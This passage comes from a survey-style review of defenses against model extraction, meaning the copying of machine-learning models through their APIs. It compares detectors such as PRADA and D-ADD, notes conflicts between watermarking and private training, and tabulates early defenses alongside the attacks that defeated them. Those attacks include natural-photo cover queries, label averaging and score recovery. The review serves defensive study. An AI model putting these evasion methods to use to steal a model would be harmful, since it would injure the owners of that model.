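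D-ADD, the defense by Mei's group, returns random labels to accounts that its detector flags, so its effect on honest clients depends on that detector. When attackers sent natural images, PRADA's AUC was 98% for flowers but 63% for digits, 50% for clothing and 42% for CIFAR-10. D-ADD's detector had an AUC of at least 97.9% on all five data sets. When honest clients of the digit classifier sent digits from a different collection, D-ADD's AUC was still 98.1%, while PRADA's fell to 35%.

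Some protections interfere with each other. In *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, Szyller and Asokan (2022) paired methods for proving ownership of a model or data set with either differentially private training or training that makes a model resist adversarial examples. Several of the pairs conflicted, and they found no settings at which both protections worked well. They found another way to avoid the conflict with private training, but it had no effect on the conflict with resistance to adversarial examples.

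The conflicts are plausible because a watermarked model has to memorize a few odd examples, and private training limits the influence of any single example. An owner with sensitive training data, such as a hospital, may therefore have to choose between protecting patients' records and being able to prove theft.

Defenses that alter an API's answers could also conflict with each other. For instance, ModelGuard-S replaces each list of confidence scores with an older one, so it would probably erase a watermark hidden in the scores.

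### The early defenses compared

The table lists the main defenses from 2016 to 2020. "Points" are the percentage points of accuracy that a Knockoff Nets copy still lost in tests by Tang and colleagues.

| Defense | What the owner needs | What honest clients lose | Strongest published attack | Protection that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to two decimals | Nothing | Differences between nearly certain scores | Knockoff Nets | Almost none for deep networks, some for linear models and trees |
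| Labels only | Nothing | All information about confidence | Averaged labels, or millions of generated queries | 2 to 18 points against averaging; generated queries reached about 93% of the victim's performance |
| Extraction status | A decision tree and a validation set or training statistics | Unknown, as nobody measured false alarms | Disguised queries, in theory | A measure of exposure without a guarantee |
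| Counting queries near boundaries | A decision tree and its training data | Little in simulations | Real data as cover | 24% to 71% of leaves, if the attacker has a tenth of the training data |
| PRADA | A log for each client and a measure of distance | Access after a false alarm | Natural photographs, many accounts | Detection of a single account that sends altered seed images |
| Filter for unfamiliar images | A specialized model and unrelated photographs | 1% to 7% of queries, or 44% for everyday objects | Relevant photographs | Attackers have to collect relevant images |
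| Reverse sigmoid | Two settings | Reliable scores and sometimes the correct label | Recovery of the scores | Under 1 point against the Bayesian attack, 2 to 10 against D-DAE |
| BDPL | A two-class model and two extra predictions per feature | Reliable labels near the boundary | Averaging over random points, not tested on BDPL itself | Up to 12% lower agreement near the boundary in its designers' tests |
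| MAD | A stand-in network and much more computing time | Reliable scores and sometimes the correct label | Recovery of the scores | Under 1 point against the Bayesian attack, 2.5 to 10 against D-DAE |
| AM | A second model and unrelated images | 0.8 to 1.5 points of accuracy on standard tests, more on unusual images | Recovery of the scores | Under half a point against the Bayesian attack, 2 to 19 against attackers without access to true scores |
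| DAWN | Public registration and a trusted judge | Correct answers to 0.03% to 0.43% of queries | Copying the copy | 8% to 23% of planted answers, when the judge requires half |

Later assessments agree with much of this. In 2025, Mei's group judged that defenses that alter everyone's answers offer minimal protection, especially against attackers who use only labels, because the changes have to be small. In 2026, Schwarzer and colleagues found that newer defenses such as QUEEN and Model-Guardian still look for unusual patterns one client at a time, as PRADA did.
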